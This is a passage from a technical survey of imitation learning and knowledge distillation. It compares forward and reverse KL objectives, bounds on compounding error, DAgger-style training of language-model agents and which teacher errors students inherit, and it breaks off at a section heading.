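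With one expert trajectory, the methods reached these fractions of the expert's score, averaged over three seeds:

| Task | Cloning | MaxEnt IRL | f-IRL, forward KL | f-IRL, reverse KL | f-IRL, Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Walker2d | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Ant | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

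The direction of the KL made almost no difference on three of the tasks. On Ant, forward KL did better (4860 ± 303 points, against 3707 ± 2278 for reverse KL), but reverse KL's results varied greatly, and with four expert trajectories the two scored almost the same (0.83 and 0.82). These results are better evidence than FAIRL's that forward KL can work well when the learner uses its own rollouts.

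The control is imperfect, though, because its gradient is exact only once the learner matches the expert. Early in training, the learner's trajectories were so unlike the expert's that the exact gradient was of little use, so in these runs Ni and colleagues computed the covariance over an equal mixture of learner and expert trajectories.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) finds the reward under which the expert's trajectories are most probable, assuming a policy that is close to optimal but somewhat random. This minimises forward KL over whole trajectories, as cloning does, yet MaxEnt IRL scored 0.88 or more on three tasks where cloning scored zero. So neither the direction of KL nor the choice between trajectories and states can explain that gap. Learning from rollouts may have helped MaxEnt IRL. It also considers only policies that make sense as the pursuit of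 some reward, which may have helped by giving the learner a reason to return to good states after a mistake. The zeros may understate how well cloning can do, because the baseline was again a network that outputs both an average action and a spread.

Ni and colleagues did find mode seeking when they tested for it directly. For a simple moving point with a known target distribution, the reward learned under forward KL had the expected mode-covering shape, and the reward learned under reverse KL had the expected mode-seeking shape. Every method still brought both KLs close to zero, because the learner could match the target.

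Ni and colleagues also dispute the description of AIRL as a reverse KL method. They argue that the original version, whose discriminator includes the policy's own action probability, doesn't minimise reverse KL between occupancy measures. Ghasemipour and colleagues used an ordinary classifier as the discriminator, and the reverse KL result holds for that version. The two versions performed very differently in the f-IRL experiments. With one trajectory on Hopper, the original scored 0.01 and the ordinary classifier version scored 0.94.

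### Reward functions compared with other design choices

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which choices affect performance. They varied more than 50 settings across ten tasks, using 11 demonstrations per task and keeping every twentieth state-action pair. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of scores across random combinations of the other settings, which approximates what a developer could get with modest tuning.

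The choice of reward function often mattered less than observation normalisation, which rescales each input to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Normalisation could greatly improve or worsen results, depending on the task. Ni and colleagues saw the same effect in the ordinary-classifier version of AIRL, which worked on three tasks only with normalisation and on HalfCheetah only without it. Comparing two divergences under one fixed normalisation setting could therefore make either one look better by accident.

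Episode length caused another false difference. GAIL's reward is always positive, so it encourages the learner to keep an episode going, and in several tasks staying upright is most of what success requires. This reward did much better than the others on tasks with variable episode lengths, but the advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues treated finished episodes as continuing in a special final state.

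FAIRL's reward did much worse than the others, mainly with reinforcement learning algorithms that reuse old experience. Orsini and colleagues suspect that its exponential term, which can produce enormous values, is the cause. Clipping the rewards helped. Ghasemipour and colleagues had used an algorithm that reuses old experience successfully, but with settings tuned specifically for FAIRL. The forward-KL version of f-IRL used the same algorithm and did well, so FAIRL's poor results probably come from its reward formula rather than from forward KL in general.

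Experiments with discriminators given only states support the state-matching explanation to some extent. These discriminators worked almost as well as those also given actions, and they worked better on a door-opening task with human demonstrations.

The human demonstrations also provided a rare test on data with several modes. A person may pause to think before acting, for example, so the same state is sometimes followed by no movement and sometimes by the useful action. GAIL's reward, based on Jensen-Shannon, did best with human demonstrations, and AIRL's, based on reverse KL, did best with demonstrations from trained policies. The mode-seeking explanation seems to predict that reverse KL would do best on the human data. Orsini and colleagues suggest that Jensen-Shannon's bounded penalty helps when an exact match is impossible. It was impossible here because people could stop when they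 had finished, while the learner always had to continue for 200 steps. Mode seeking can also pick the wrong mode. If people usually pause in a given state, a learner that kept only the most common response would never move. But the human data covered just two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and some of the hammering demonstrations were probably failures.

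## Compounding errors: when a learner reaches states its teacher never showed

The control experiments suggested that practice in the states the learner itself reaches may matter more than the direction of the KL divergence. Behaviour cloning provides no such practice, so its errors can compound. Since at least 2010, researchers have studied how much damage this can do, and their answer has changed.

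### How an error rate becomes a total cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, for a fixed error rate, a learner's extra cost over the expert's can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task. The error rate is the chance that the learner departs from the expert's action, averaged over the states the expert visits. The result assumes that every step costs between 0 and 1 and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

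Until its first mistake, the learner passes through the same states as the expert would, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t, the error rate at that step. The training loss gives no information about what happens afterwards. In the worst case, the learner pays the full cost of 1 at that step and every later one:

extra cost ≤ Σ_t ε_t · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ_t ε_t = T²ε

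With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1,000, which is vacuous because the total cost can't exceed 1,000 anyway. If mistakes were independent and each added 1 to the total cost, the learner would make one mistake on average and have a 37% chance of making none (0.999^1,000). If the first mistake ruined every later step, the chance of a perfect run would still be 37%, but the expected cost would rise from 1 to 368, so compounding error depends entirely on what happens after the first mistake.

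Some problems do behave this badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example whose formula gives 284 expected mistakes for the same T and ε. The formula matches a chain in which one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until another mistake reverses it.

### Labelling the learner's own states

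Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). It trains a first policy on the expert's recordings, then runs it. The expert labels every state the policy visits with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these labeled states to the dataset, retrains on all the data so far, and repeats. In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better one would never reach.

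The guarantee comes from moving the point of handover one step at a time. Let the learner act for t steps and the expert finish the task, then let the learner act for t + 1 steps. The expected cost changes only if the learner departs from the expert at step t + 1, in a state that the learner itself reached. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up all T changes gives

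extra cost ≤ u · T · ε′

where ε′ is the error rate in the learner's own states. With u = 1 and ε′ = 0.001, the bound is 1. A driver who drifts within a lane can steer back at little cost, so u is small. A driver who goes over a cliff can't, and then u can be as large as T, which brings back the quadratic bound.

Comparing 1,000 with 1 overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε and ε′ are different error rates. A cloned driver might have an error rate of 0.001 on the road and 0.3 in a ditch. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger is guaranteed to have produced a policy that does nearly as well in the states it visits as the best single policy does on all the states collected. If no available policy handles all of those states, ε′ stays high. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights.

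### What adversarial imitation gains

Adversarial methods also train in the learner's own states, but without new labels. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) compared GAIL with cloning on endless tasks that weight a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The effective length of such a task is 1/(1 − γ), or 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. The paper proved that cloning loses at most 2√2·R_max·√ε/(1 − γ)² in value, where R_max is the largest possible reward in a step and ε is now the forward KL between actions, averaged over the expert's states. For GAIL, the bound grows only with 1/(1 − γ). *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the GAIL bound explicitly as 2√2·R_max·√D/(1 − γ), where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between occupancy measures.

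If R_max is 1 and both ε and D are 0.001, the bounds are about 89,000 for cloning and 89 for GAIL, while the largest possible loss is 2,000. But ε and D measure different things, and D is harder to make small. As the previous section showed, the forward KL between occupancy measures can be up to T times cloning's per-step loss. Substituting that into a bound linear in T makes the bound grow as T to the power 1.5, so part of GAIL's apparent advantage comes from stating its bound in terms of D rather than ε.

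Xu and colleagues also warn that a Jensen-Shannon estimate can be unreliable even with enough samples, and they don't claim that GAIL is better overall.

### Log loss when the learner can represent the expert

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how well cloning does after n complete demonstrations. They assumed the log loss used in SFT, and a learner that chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's. Their guarantee concerns the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole trajectories:

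D_H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P − √Q)²

This is the f-divergence with f(t) = (√t − 1)², and it lies between 0 and 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, cloning achieves

D_H² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

The run length T doesn't appear in the bound. For a deterministic expert, the expected loss in reward can be bounded using m, the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a run. Their runs are identical until the first departure, so m is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. Measuring errors on the learner's states instead of the expert's therefore adds no factor of T. A run with a departure loses at most R, the range of the total reward, and m is at most 4·D_H², so the expected loss is at most 4R·D_H².

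The older bound fits the same reasoning, with m ≤ Tε and R = T. The newer bound is better because log loss is guaranteed to reduce m in proportion to 1/n, however long the task is. With a billion candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 2% of R at any length. A real network has far more than a billion possible settings, so the formula doesn't give a usable number for a language model. Even the bound's independence of task length requires log|Π| to stay constant as T grows. That is plausible for a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position. If each step had a separate policy, log|Π| would grow with T, and so would the bound on m.

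When every step has its own reward, R = T and the loss grows linearly with episode length, a rate that had seemed to require DAgger. Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can beat this rate in general. Their counterexample has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. The limit holds there even for learners that can query the expert, and even though every mistake is recoverable.

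Querying the expert can still help for other reasons. In another of their examples, the expert's first action is random in a complicated way, and its second action is a simple correction for the first. Cloning has to learn the complicated first action, whereas DAgger can learn just the correction.

Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the share of reward that cloning lost did not rise significantly as the task got longer. It did rise on a text task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute the rise to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences, which makes the set Π larger.

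### When no available learner matches the expert

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, kept the log loss and the demonstrations but dropped the assumption that Π contains the expert's policy. This assumption, called realizability, is the premise that separates the two results. Without it, the aim is to do nearly as well as the best policy in Π:

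D_H²(learner, expert) ≤ C · min over π in Π of D_H²(π, expert) + sampling error

The approximation factor C is 1 if the learner does as well as the best available policy. For log loss, C can grow in proportion to T, even with unlimited data.

Response length can change which learner has the lower log loss. Suppose responses have 1,000 tokens. Learner A matches the expert except on one prompt in a thousand, where it gives each of the expert's tokens a tenth of the expert's probability. Learner B has an 86% chance on every prompt of starting with a token the expert would never use, and otherwise copies the expert exactly. A's forward KL is 0.001 × 1,000 × log 10 = 2.30 nats, and B's is log(1/0.14) = 1.97. Minimizing log loss therefore means choosing B, even though A is much closer to the expert in squared Hellinger distance (about 0.002, compared with 1.25 for B). If responses had only 100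 tokens, A's forward KL would be 0.23 and B's would still be 1.97, so minimizing log loss would mean choosing A.

The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator keeps C constant at any length. It compares the probabilities that candidate policies assign to whole demonstrations, using a bounded function instead of the logarithm so that a few extreme cases can't dominate as they do for A. But it requires solving a minimax problem over products of T ratios, which makes it impractical for large models.

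Objectives that add up a separate loss for each token can't match it. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, C grows at least linearly with T for all such objectives and for some methods that query the expert. The problem they constructed has a separate policy for each position, unlike a transformer, and the best policy's squared distance from the expert is 2^−T, so at T = 1,000 even a thousand times that distance is negligible. The theorem therefore rules out a better general guarantee but doesn't show serious harm. Their result for log loss alone is more worrying, because the learned policy's squared distance can be constant even when the best policy's is only about 1/T.

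C also leaves out any error that the best policy can't avoid. If a small model has to get every token slightly wrong, even its best version will drift further from the expert as responses get longer.

Near-realizability can be enough, depending on the measure of closeness. Foster and colleagues recover a guarantee that doesn't depend on T if some policy in Π has a small chi-squared divergence from the expert over whole trajectories. This condition is hard to meet for long text. If each of 1,000 independent tokens has a chi-squared divergence of 0.001, the divergence over the whole sequence is 1.001^1000 − 1, or about 1.72.

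### Which premises hold for text

DAgger needs expert labels for the states the learner reaches. These states are easy to generate because text has known transitions, but the labels are harder to get. Pretraining on human text has no practical equivalent of DAgger, since people would have to continue millions of flawed drafts. A teacher model can easily supply such labels.

Experts in text are stochastic because people continue the same passage in many ways, and this slows learning. If each response gets a single score between 0 and 1, the learner's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most D_H, without the square. With the same billion policies and 10,000 demonstrations, that bound is about 7%, and halving it takes four times as much data. If every step has its own reward, Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed to learn from a stochastic expert can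 grow with T², even when the learner can ask the expert questions. The number grows linearly with T if no single action is much better or worse than the expert's average choice.

Realizability is doubtful for much of language model training. Rohatgi and colleagues note that it may fail, for example, when a model of limited capacity learns the distribution of internet text, or when a small student learns from a powerful teacher. Realizability is more plausible when a model trains on responses from another model of the same design.

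Whether a language model can recover from a mistake depends partly on how people score its text. A robot can steer back to a state that the expert visits, but a wrong token stays in the model's context. The model can still write a correction, which may take only a sentence in a conversation. In a calculation where only the final answer counts, a correction can restore the full score. If the scoring rejects any response containing an error, a correction can't restore the score.

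Fewer of these premises hold for agents, which use tools over many turns. A command's result depends on the environment as well as the model, and some commands are hard to undo. Agents' tasks are also long. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, report that software repairs can take up to 80 turns, and each turn can contain many tokens.

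### Early measurements in generated text

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) measured how errors accumulate in a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the Wikitext-103 dataset stood in for the expert. Given the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages, the model continued the text up to a total of 512 tokens. The researchers calculated how much its error on its own text exceeded the error expected without accumulation.

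The excess grew almost linearly with length, so the total error grew nearly quadratically. The excess was 39% with ordinary sampling, 61% when the model always chose the most likely token, and 70% with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once. But the quadratic part was small compared with the worst-case bound, which would allow an excess of about 51,000% at 512 tokens.

Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts held-out text, did not capture this accumulation of errors, so a developer watching it could miss the problem. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with error per token on human text, but only 0.40 with error per token on text the model generated.

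These results are weak evidence about today's models, and the stand-in expert may have been unreliable on GPT-2's stranger outputs. The decoding methods with less excess error also produced less repetition, but decoding affects repetition directly, so accumulated error may not explain the difference. Arora and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by He and colleagues, which concluded that language models can recover from their own errors.

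### Evidence from multi-turn agents

A model's past errors can cause new ones even when the task gets no harder. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes tests by Sinha and colleagues in which Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters looked up numbers and kept a running sum. Accuracy per step fell over time, and past errors led to new ones regardless of model size, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Letting the models reason before answering removed this effect, so it isn't inevitable even for models that learned mainly by imitation.

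*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested other remedies. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns improved performance because fewer old errors remained in its context. This only works when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. Prompting models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

Lauffer and colleagues looked for drift in software-repair agents. They trained student models to imitate runs by an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then converted each partial run into a numerical representation of its content. The distance between the student's and the expert's runs dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, while two samples of the expert's own runs stayed close together. This distance also reflects harmless differences in style, so it shows that students reach different histories but not that they perform worse there.

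One remedy, on-policy expert corrections, lets the student start a task and hands control to the expert at a random turn. The method keeps only runs whose final code passes the tests, and trains the student only on the expert's turns. This teaches the student how to continue from situations it got into itself. Unlike in DAgger, the expert finishes the task, so tests can check the result, but DAgger's theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

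On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a 32-billion-parameter student solved 39.0% after training on 961 corrected runs and 961 ordinary expert runs. After training on 2,000 ordinary expert runs instead, it solved 34.4%, or 23 fewer problems. The loss and the expert were the same, so the gain probably came from the different starting states, although 23 problems isn't a large margin. In a smaller comparison, later handovers helped slightly more. The student solved 32.6% of problems with handovers at turns 16 to 30 and 31.0% with handovers at turns 0 to 6.

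Training on the student's turns as well as the expert's nearly eliminated the gain. With the best mixture of data, the score rose from 31.2% to 40.0% when the loss covered only the expert's turns, but only to 31.8% when it also covered the student's. All the runs in the data had passed their tests, so filtering for success wasn't enough. The student needed to train in states it had reached itself, with the expert's actions as the target.

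A method closer to the original DAgger also worked. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) chose at random whether the student or the teacher acted on each turn, and gave the student more turns as training progressed. The teacher labelled every turn, and the student trained on those labels with the usual SFT loss. They also tested a version in which the student started and the teacher finished. The table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that each student solved.

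| Training method | Whose states the student trained on | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT | Teacher's | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | Both | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixture | Both | 27.3% | 29.8% |

On-policy distillation, which the next section covers, minimised reverse KL in states the student reached alone. The DAgger-style method used a forward KL loss and did better. Li and colleagues think the teacher's early help explains the difference, because a weak student acting alone often gets stuck before it reaches useful states.

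They also measured the reverse KL from student to teacher on text the 4B student had generated. It fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 under SFT, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, which is what one would expect if the student was fitting the teacher's states at the expense of its own. It stayed near 0.10 under the DAgger-style method. But the SFT data included only successful runs, so the methods differed in more than their training states.

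All these methods assume that the teacher gives good guidance after a student's mistake. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, question that assumption for long mathematical reasoning. They found that a teacher's next-token predictions on student-written reasoning moved further from its predictions on its own reasoning as the text got longer. Some of that change is appropriate, since a flawed argument needs a different continuation, but a teacher may also be unreliable on text unlike its own.

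One method lets the student continue until the teacher assigns a step too low a probability, with a looser limit where the teacher is uncertain. The method then returns to a point before the reasoning started to go wrong and has the teacher continue from there. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the teacher's correction after it, so the student trains on an example of recovery. This improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

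## Distillation: the divergence and the source of training text as separate choices

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model. The teacher can give a probability for every possible next token after any partial text, including text the student wrote, so developers can choose the divergence and the source of the training text independently.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, write the objective in a form that keeps the two choices apart:

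L = E over responses from μ of [ Σ_t D( p(·|s_t), π(·|s_t) ) ]

Here p is the teacher, π is the student, and s_t is the prompt plus the tokens before position t. D is any divergence between the two next-token distributions, and μ is the source of the training text.

### The four combinations

Ordinary distillation uses forward KL on the teacher's text. The simplest version is SFT on the teacher's responses, which doesn't require the teacher's probabilities.

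Gu, Dong and colleagues changed both choices in *MiniLLM* (2024), which minimises reverse KL on text the student writes. They argued that a small student can't cover everything a large teacher does, so it should concentrate on what the teacher does often. They reported that this method produced better responses than ordinary distillation in several model families. But because both choices changed, the improvement can't be credited to reverse KL alone.

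*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) introduced generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), which sets the divergence separately from the share of training text that the student writes. In tests on summarisation, translation and school mathematics, training on the student's own text helped on all three tasks, but the best divergence depended on the task.

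| | Teacher's text (off-policy) | Student's text (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Ordinary distillation, SFT on teacher responses | GKD with forward KL |
| Reverse KL | Possible with access to the teacher's probabilities, but unusual | MiniLLM, GKD with reverse KL |

By the chain rule, the forward KL between whole-response distributions equals the expected sum of per-token forward KLs on text sampled from the teacher. The whole-response reverse KL equals the expected sum of per-token reverse KLs on text sampled from the student, which is why papers so often pair reverse KL with on-policy data.

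Most on-policy methods don't fully minimise the whole-response reverse KL. They treat the sampled text as fixed when they compute the gradient, so the gradient ignores how each token affects the divergence at later tokens. A widely used recipe from Thinking Machines Lab simplifies this further by scoring only the token the student sampled, with a reward of log(p/π). This is AIRL's reward, except that the ratio comes from the teacher instead of a discriminator. Unlike AIRL's learner, though, the student isn't rewarded for reaching better states.

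### Adversarial distillation from text alone

Companies that sell access to their models often return only text, which rules out computing reverse KL directly. Generative Adversarial Distillation, which Ye, Dong and colleagues published in late 2025, is GAIL's closest descendant among language model methods. It trains a discriminator to tell the student's responses from the teacher's, and uses the discriminator's score for each student response as the student's reward.

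The discriminator compares a teacher response and a student response to the same prompt. It scores whole responses, so early tokens get credit for what follows. If the discriminator were perfect, its score for a response would equal the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt, and the student would be minimising whole-response reverse KL. A real discriminator can fall well short of that, as in any adversarial method.

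### When the divergence can matter

Zucchet and Linderman show that when the student is already close to the teacher, forward and reverse KL have the same gradient to first order, for any fixed source of text. The reverse KL gradient weights each token by log(π/p), which is approximately 1 − p/π when π and p are close. Substituting this approximation into the reverse KL gradient gives the forward KL gradient. After rescaling, the same holds for every f-divergence whose generator has a second derivative at 1. That includes Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared but not total variation, whose generator has a kink at 1.

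The student is "close" to the teacher here only if the log ratio is small for every token. Suppose the teacher gives a token probability 0.001 and the student gives it 0.000001. The probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand, but the gap adds only about 0.006 nats to forward KL. Average KL can therefore be low even when there are many such gaps, and the two gradients differ most on these tokens.

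Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025) challenged the mode-seeking account more broadly in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*. They argued that this account comes from fitting a single bell curve to a target with several peaks, whereas a language model can put any probability on any token. Both directions of KL then have the same minimum, and students trained for long enough converge to it. The two directions differ early in training, when forward KL mainly fits the tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability (the head) and reverse KL mainly fits those to which it assigns low probability (the tail).

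Wu and colleagues' argument is right about a single next-token distribution, but a student uses the same weights in every context, so it may be able to match the teacher in any one context but not in all of them at once. If it can't match the teacher in all of them, the two directions of KL have different minima however long training lasts. Their result is therefore best taken as a warning against using the bell-curve picture when the student has enough capacity to match the teacher.

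### Why forward KL raises entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For a student trained with forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman proved an exact relation:

average student entropy = average teacher entropy + average KL(p‖π)

It holds at any stationary point of training, where small changes to the weights do not alter the loss to first order. It also requires a softmax output layer, which standard language models have. This layer turns each token's score z, called a logit, into a probability proportional to exp(z).

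The proof asks what happens if every logit is multiplied by 1 + ε, which makes the student slightly more confident everywhere. Rescaling the last layer's weights does this, so at a stationary point the change can't affect the loss to first order. In one context, the loss changes at the rate

g = E_π[z] − E_p[z]

so g must average to zero over contexts. Now write Z for the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. The student's entropy is log Z − E_π[z], and its cross-entropy with the teacher is log Z − E_p[z]. These differ by g, so their averages are equal. Cross-entropy is also the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, which gives the relation above.

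On average, the student can't end up more certain than the teacher, and any failure to match the teacher appears as extra uncertainty. This holds whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, provided the text stays fixed. It doesn't guarantee that the student has higher entropy than the teacher in every context.

In pretraining and SFT, the "teacher" is the distribution that produced the data. Nobody knows its entropy, but the relation still predicts that a model's entropy equals its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that this held closely for the OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and for the smaller Pythia models. Each model matched the prediction on the data it was last trained on. After SFT, the OLMo models no longer matched it on pretraining data.

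Entropy fell during SFT even though SFT minimises forward KL. The relation between forward KL and entropy compares the student with its current target, and SFT data are much less varied than web text. A drop in entropy after SFT is therefore no evidence that training was mode seeking.

### When reverse KL lowers entropy

Reverse KL has no matching guarantee. For example, suppose the student can't tell two contexts apart and must use the same distribution over three tokens in both. The best distribution under forward KL is the average of the teacher's two distributions, while under reverse KL it is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1.

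| Teacher's distributions in the two contexts | Teacher's entropy | Student's entropy, forward KL | Student's entropy, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.499, 0.499, 0.002) and (0.002, 0.499, 0.499) | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.43 |
| (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.998, 0.001) | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

In the first row, the middle token is acceptable in both contexts. The reverse KL student puts 89% of its probability on it, so its distribution is more concentrated than the teacher's. In the second row, no token is acceptable in both contexts, so the student has to split its probability, and its entropy rises far above the teacher's.

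Zucchet and Linderman found the same switch in a toy language model with a 64-token vocabulary. The model had a single layer of weights and had to match a separate teacher distribution in each of up to 67,584 contexts. Reverse KL usually lowered entropy, but raised it when there were too many contexts for the model to fit or when the teacher distributions were too spread out.

The second cause follows from writing reverse KL as −E_π[log p] minus the student's entropy. Minimising the first term pushes the student towards tokens with high probability under the teacher. When the teacher gives tokens nearly equal probability, that term barely changes with the student's choice, and the entropy term pushes the student's entropy up. As the teacher's distribution approaches uniform, every f-divergence whose function f has a second derivative at 1 leads to the same solution.

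They also tried the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, which interpolates between forward and reverse KL. Early in training, entropy fell smoothly as the weight on reverse KL grew, but at convergence it dropped abruptly at a certain weight.

In real distillation runs, reverse KL probably lowers entropy rather than raises it. In Zucchet and Linderman's language model experiments, the average entropy of students trained with reverse KL never rose above the teacher's, although they expect it to do so in some individual contexts.

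### Changing one choice at a time

Zucchet and Linderman ran all four combinations of divergence and text source to find out which choice accounts for the low entropy of on-policy distillation. They tested each combination with Qwen3-0.6B-Base as the student and Qwen3 teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for twelve runs in total. Each run trained the student on mathematics problems for 800 steps and computed the divergence over the full vocabulary.

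Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both sources of text. The direction of the KL affected entropy two to three times as much as the source of the text did. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly compared with training on the teacher's, so the low entropy of on-policy distillation comes from reverse KL rather than from the on-policy data.

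Each run used a single random seed, but the pattern held for all three teachers. The off-policy data also excluded the roughly one third of the teacher's responses that hadn't reached a final answer in time, so the two sources differed in more than which model wrote the text. This weakens the estimated effect of the source more than the estimated effect of the divergence's direction.

Accuracy may follow a different pattern. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) reran GKD with a Qwen3-8B teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, varying the share of text the student wrote and, separately, the direction of the KL. The scores are average percent accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

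| Text written by the student | Divergence | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Forward KL | 64.5 | 35.6 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| 80% | Forward KL | 65.3 | 37.5 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 100% | Forward KL | 67.2 | 38.4 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| 100% | Reverse KL | 67.8 | 39.1 | 8.3 | 6.3 |

Increasing the share of student text from half to all raised the average of the four scores by 2.3 points. Switching from forward to reverse KL then raised it by 0.4, which is too little to mean much. (The AIME24 gap between the last two rows is two correct answers out of 240.) This resembles the robotics results, where training on states the learner itself reached affected performance more than the direction of the KL did.

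Implementation details can outweigh both effects. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied forward KL to the student's text but included only the teacher's most likely tokens, to save memory. The student's average on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 41.3% to 1.4%, whereas reverse KL raised it to 46.8%. They attribute the drop to the shortened token list, not to forward KL itself. Zucchet and Linderman also found a paper that describes its loss as reverse KL while its code uses forward KL.

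### Which teacher errors a student picks up

A student can also copy its teacher's mistakes, and the direction of the KL made a large difference to this in one experiment. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to make one mistake. When asked to score eight items and return a list, the teachers closed the list after the seventh item about 20% of the time. The students almost never did this at the start. Each student then trained on its own text for 42 steps, with either forward or reverse KL.

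Across four model families, forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05. In a test on a pair of Llama models, with the divergence computed over the full vocabulary, 497 of 2,424 sampled answers contained the error after training with forward KL, and none did after reverse KL.

Li and colleagues argue that the difference lies in how fast a student learns something it rarely does. Students that already made the error in 1–4% of their answers did reach about the teacher's rate under reverse KL. Mode seeking can make a student drop a minority behaviour such as this error, but it doesn't explain the difference here, because these students were able to match the teacher and so both directions of KL had the same minimum.

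Let a be the student's probability of making the error at the point of decision, b the teacher's probability and η the learning rate. If the logits could move freely, one step would change the log-odds of the error, logit a = log(a/(1 − a)), by

reverse KL: 2η · a(1 − a) · (logit b − logit a)

forward KL: 2η · (b − a)

The reverse KL update contains the factor a. When the student almost never takes an action, this factor makes the update tiny, however strongly the teacher prefers the action. Swapping the two probabilities shows the other side of this:

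| Student's probability a | Teacher's probability b | Change under reverse KL, divided by η | Change under forward KL, divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.2 | +0.008 | +0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.0007 | −1.88 | −0.40 |

By these formulas, reverse KL is about 50 times slower than forward KL at adding the behaviour the student lacks, but nearly five times faster at removing the behaviour the teacher avoids. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that reverse KL corrects the tail first.

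Li and colleagues then tested the explanation. They rescaled the reverse KL gradient to the size of the forward KL gradient, only at the point where the student decides whether to close the list, and left its direction unchanged. With this change, 584 of 2,424 answers from the Llama pair now contained the error. Shrinking the forward KL gradient to the reverse KL size at that point eliminated the error under forward KL. On a Qwen3 pair, the same reduction only roughly halved the number of errors, so gradients elsewhere in the text matter too.

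The formulas correctly predict which direction of KL passes on the error and where training ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. Parameters are shared across contexts, so updates made in other contexts can change a rare decision. Reverse KL only delayed the error in three of eight Qwen3 runs, which came to make it about as often as the teacher when training ran five times longer. The other five runs stayed near zero.

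The protection is also narrow. Reverse KL passed on the error within 42 steps to a Qwen3 student that had made it in only 0.11% of its answers. It also passed on the error while correcting a related habit in a student that often ran past the end of the list. Training that student to stop at the end also taught it to stop too early. In a much larger mathematics run, students picked up the teacher's phrases that they hadn't been using, however rare those phrases had been.

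A developer who tests only a student's most likely answer could miss an inherited error. The Qwen3 students' most likely answers stayed almost perfect while their sampled answers contained the error at the teacher's rate. Whether reverse KL also delays rare good behaviours is untested, though the formulas don't distinguish good behaviours from bad ones.

### Using both directions

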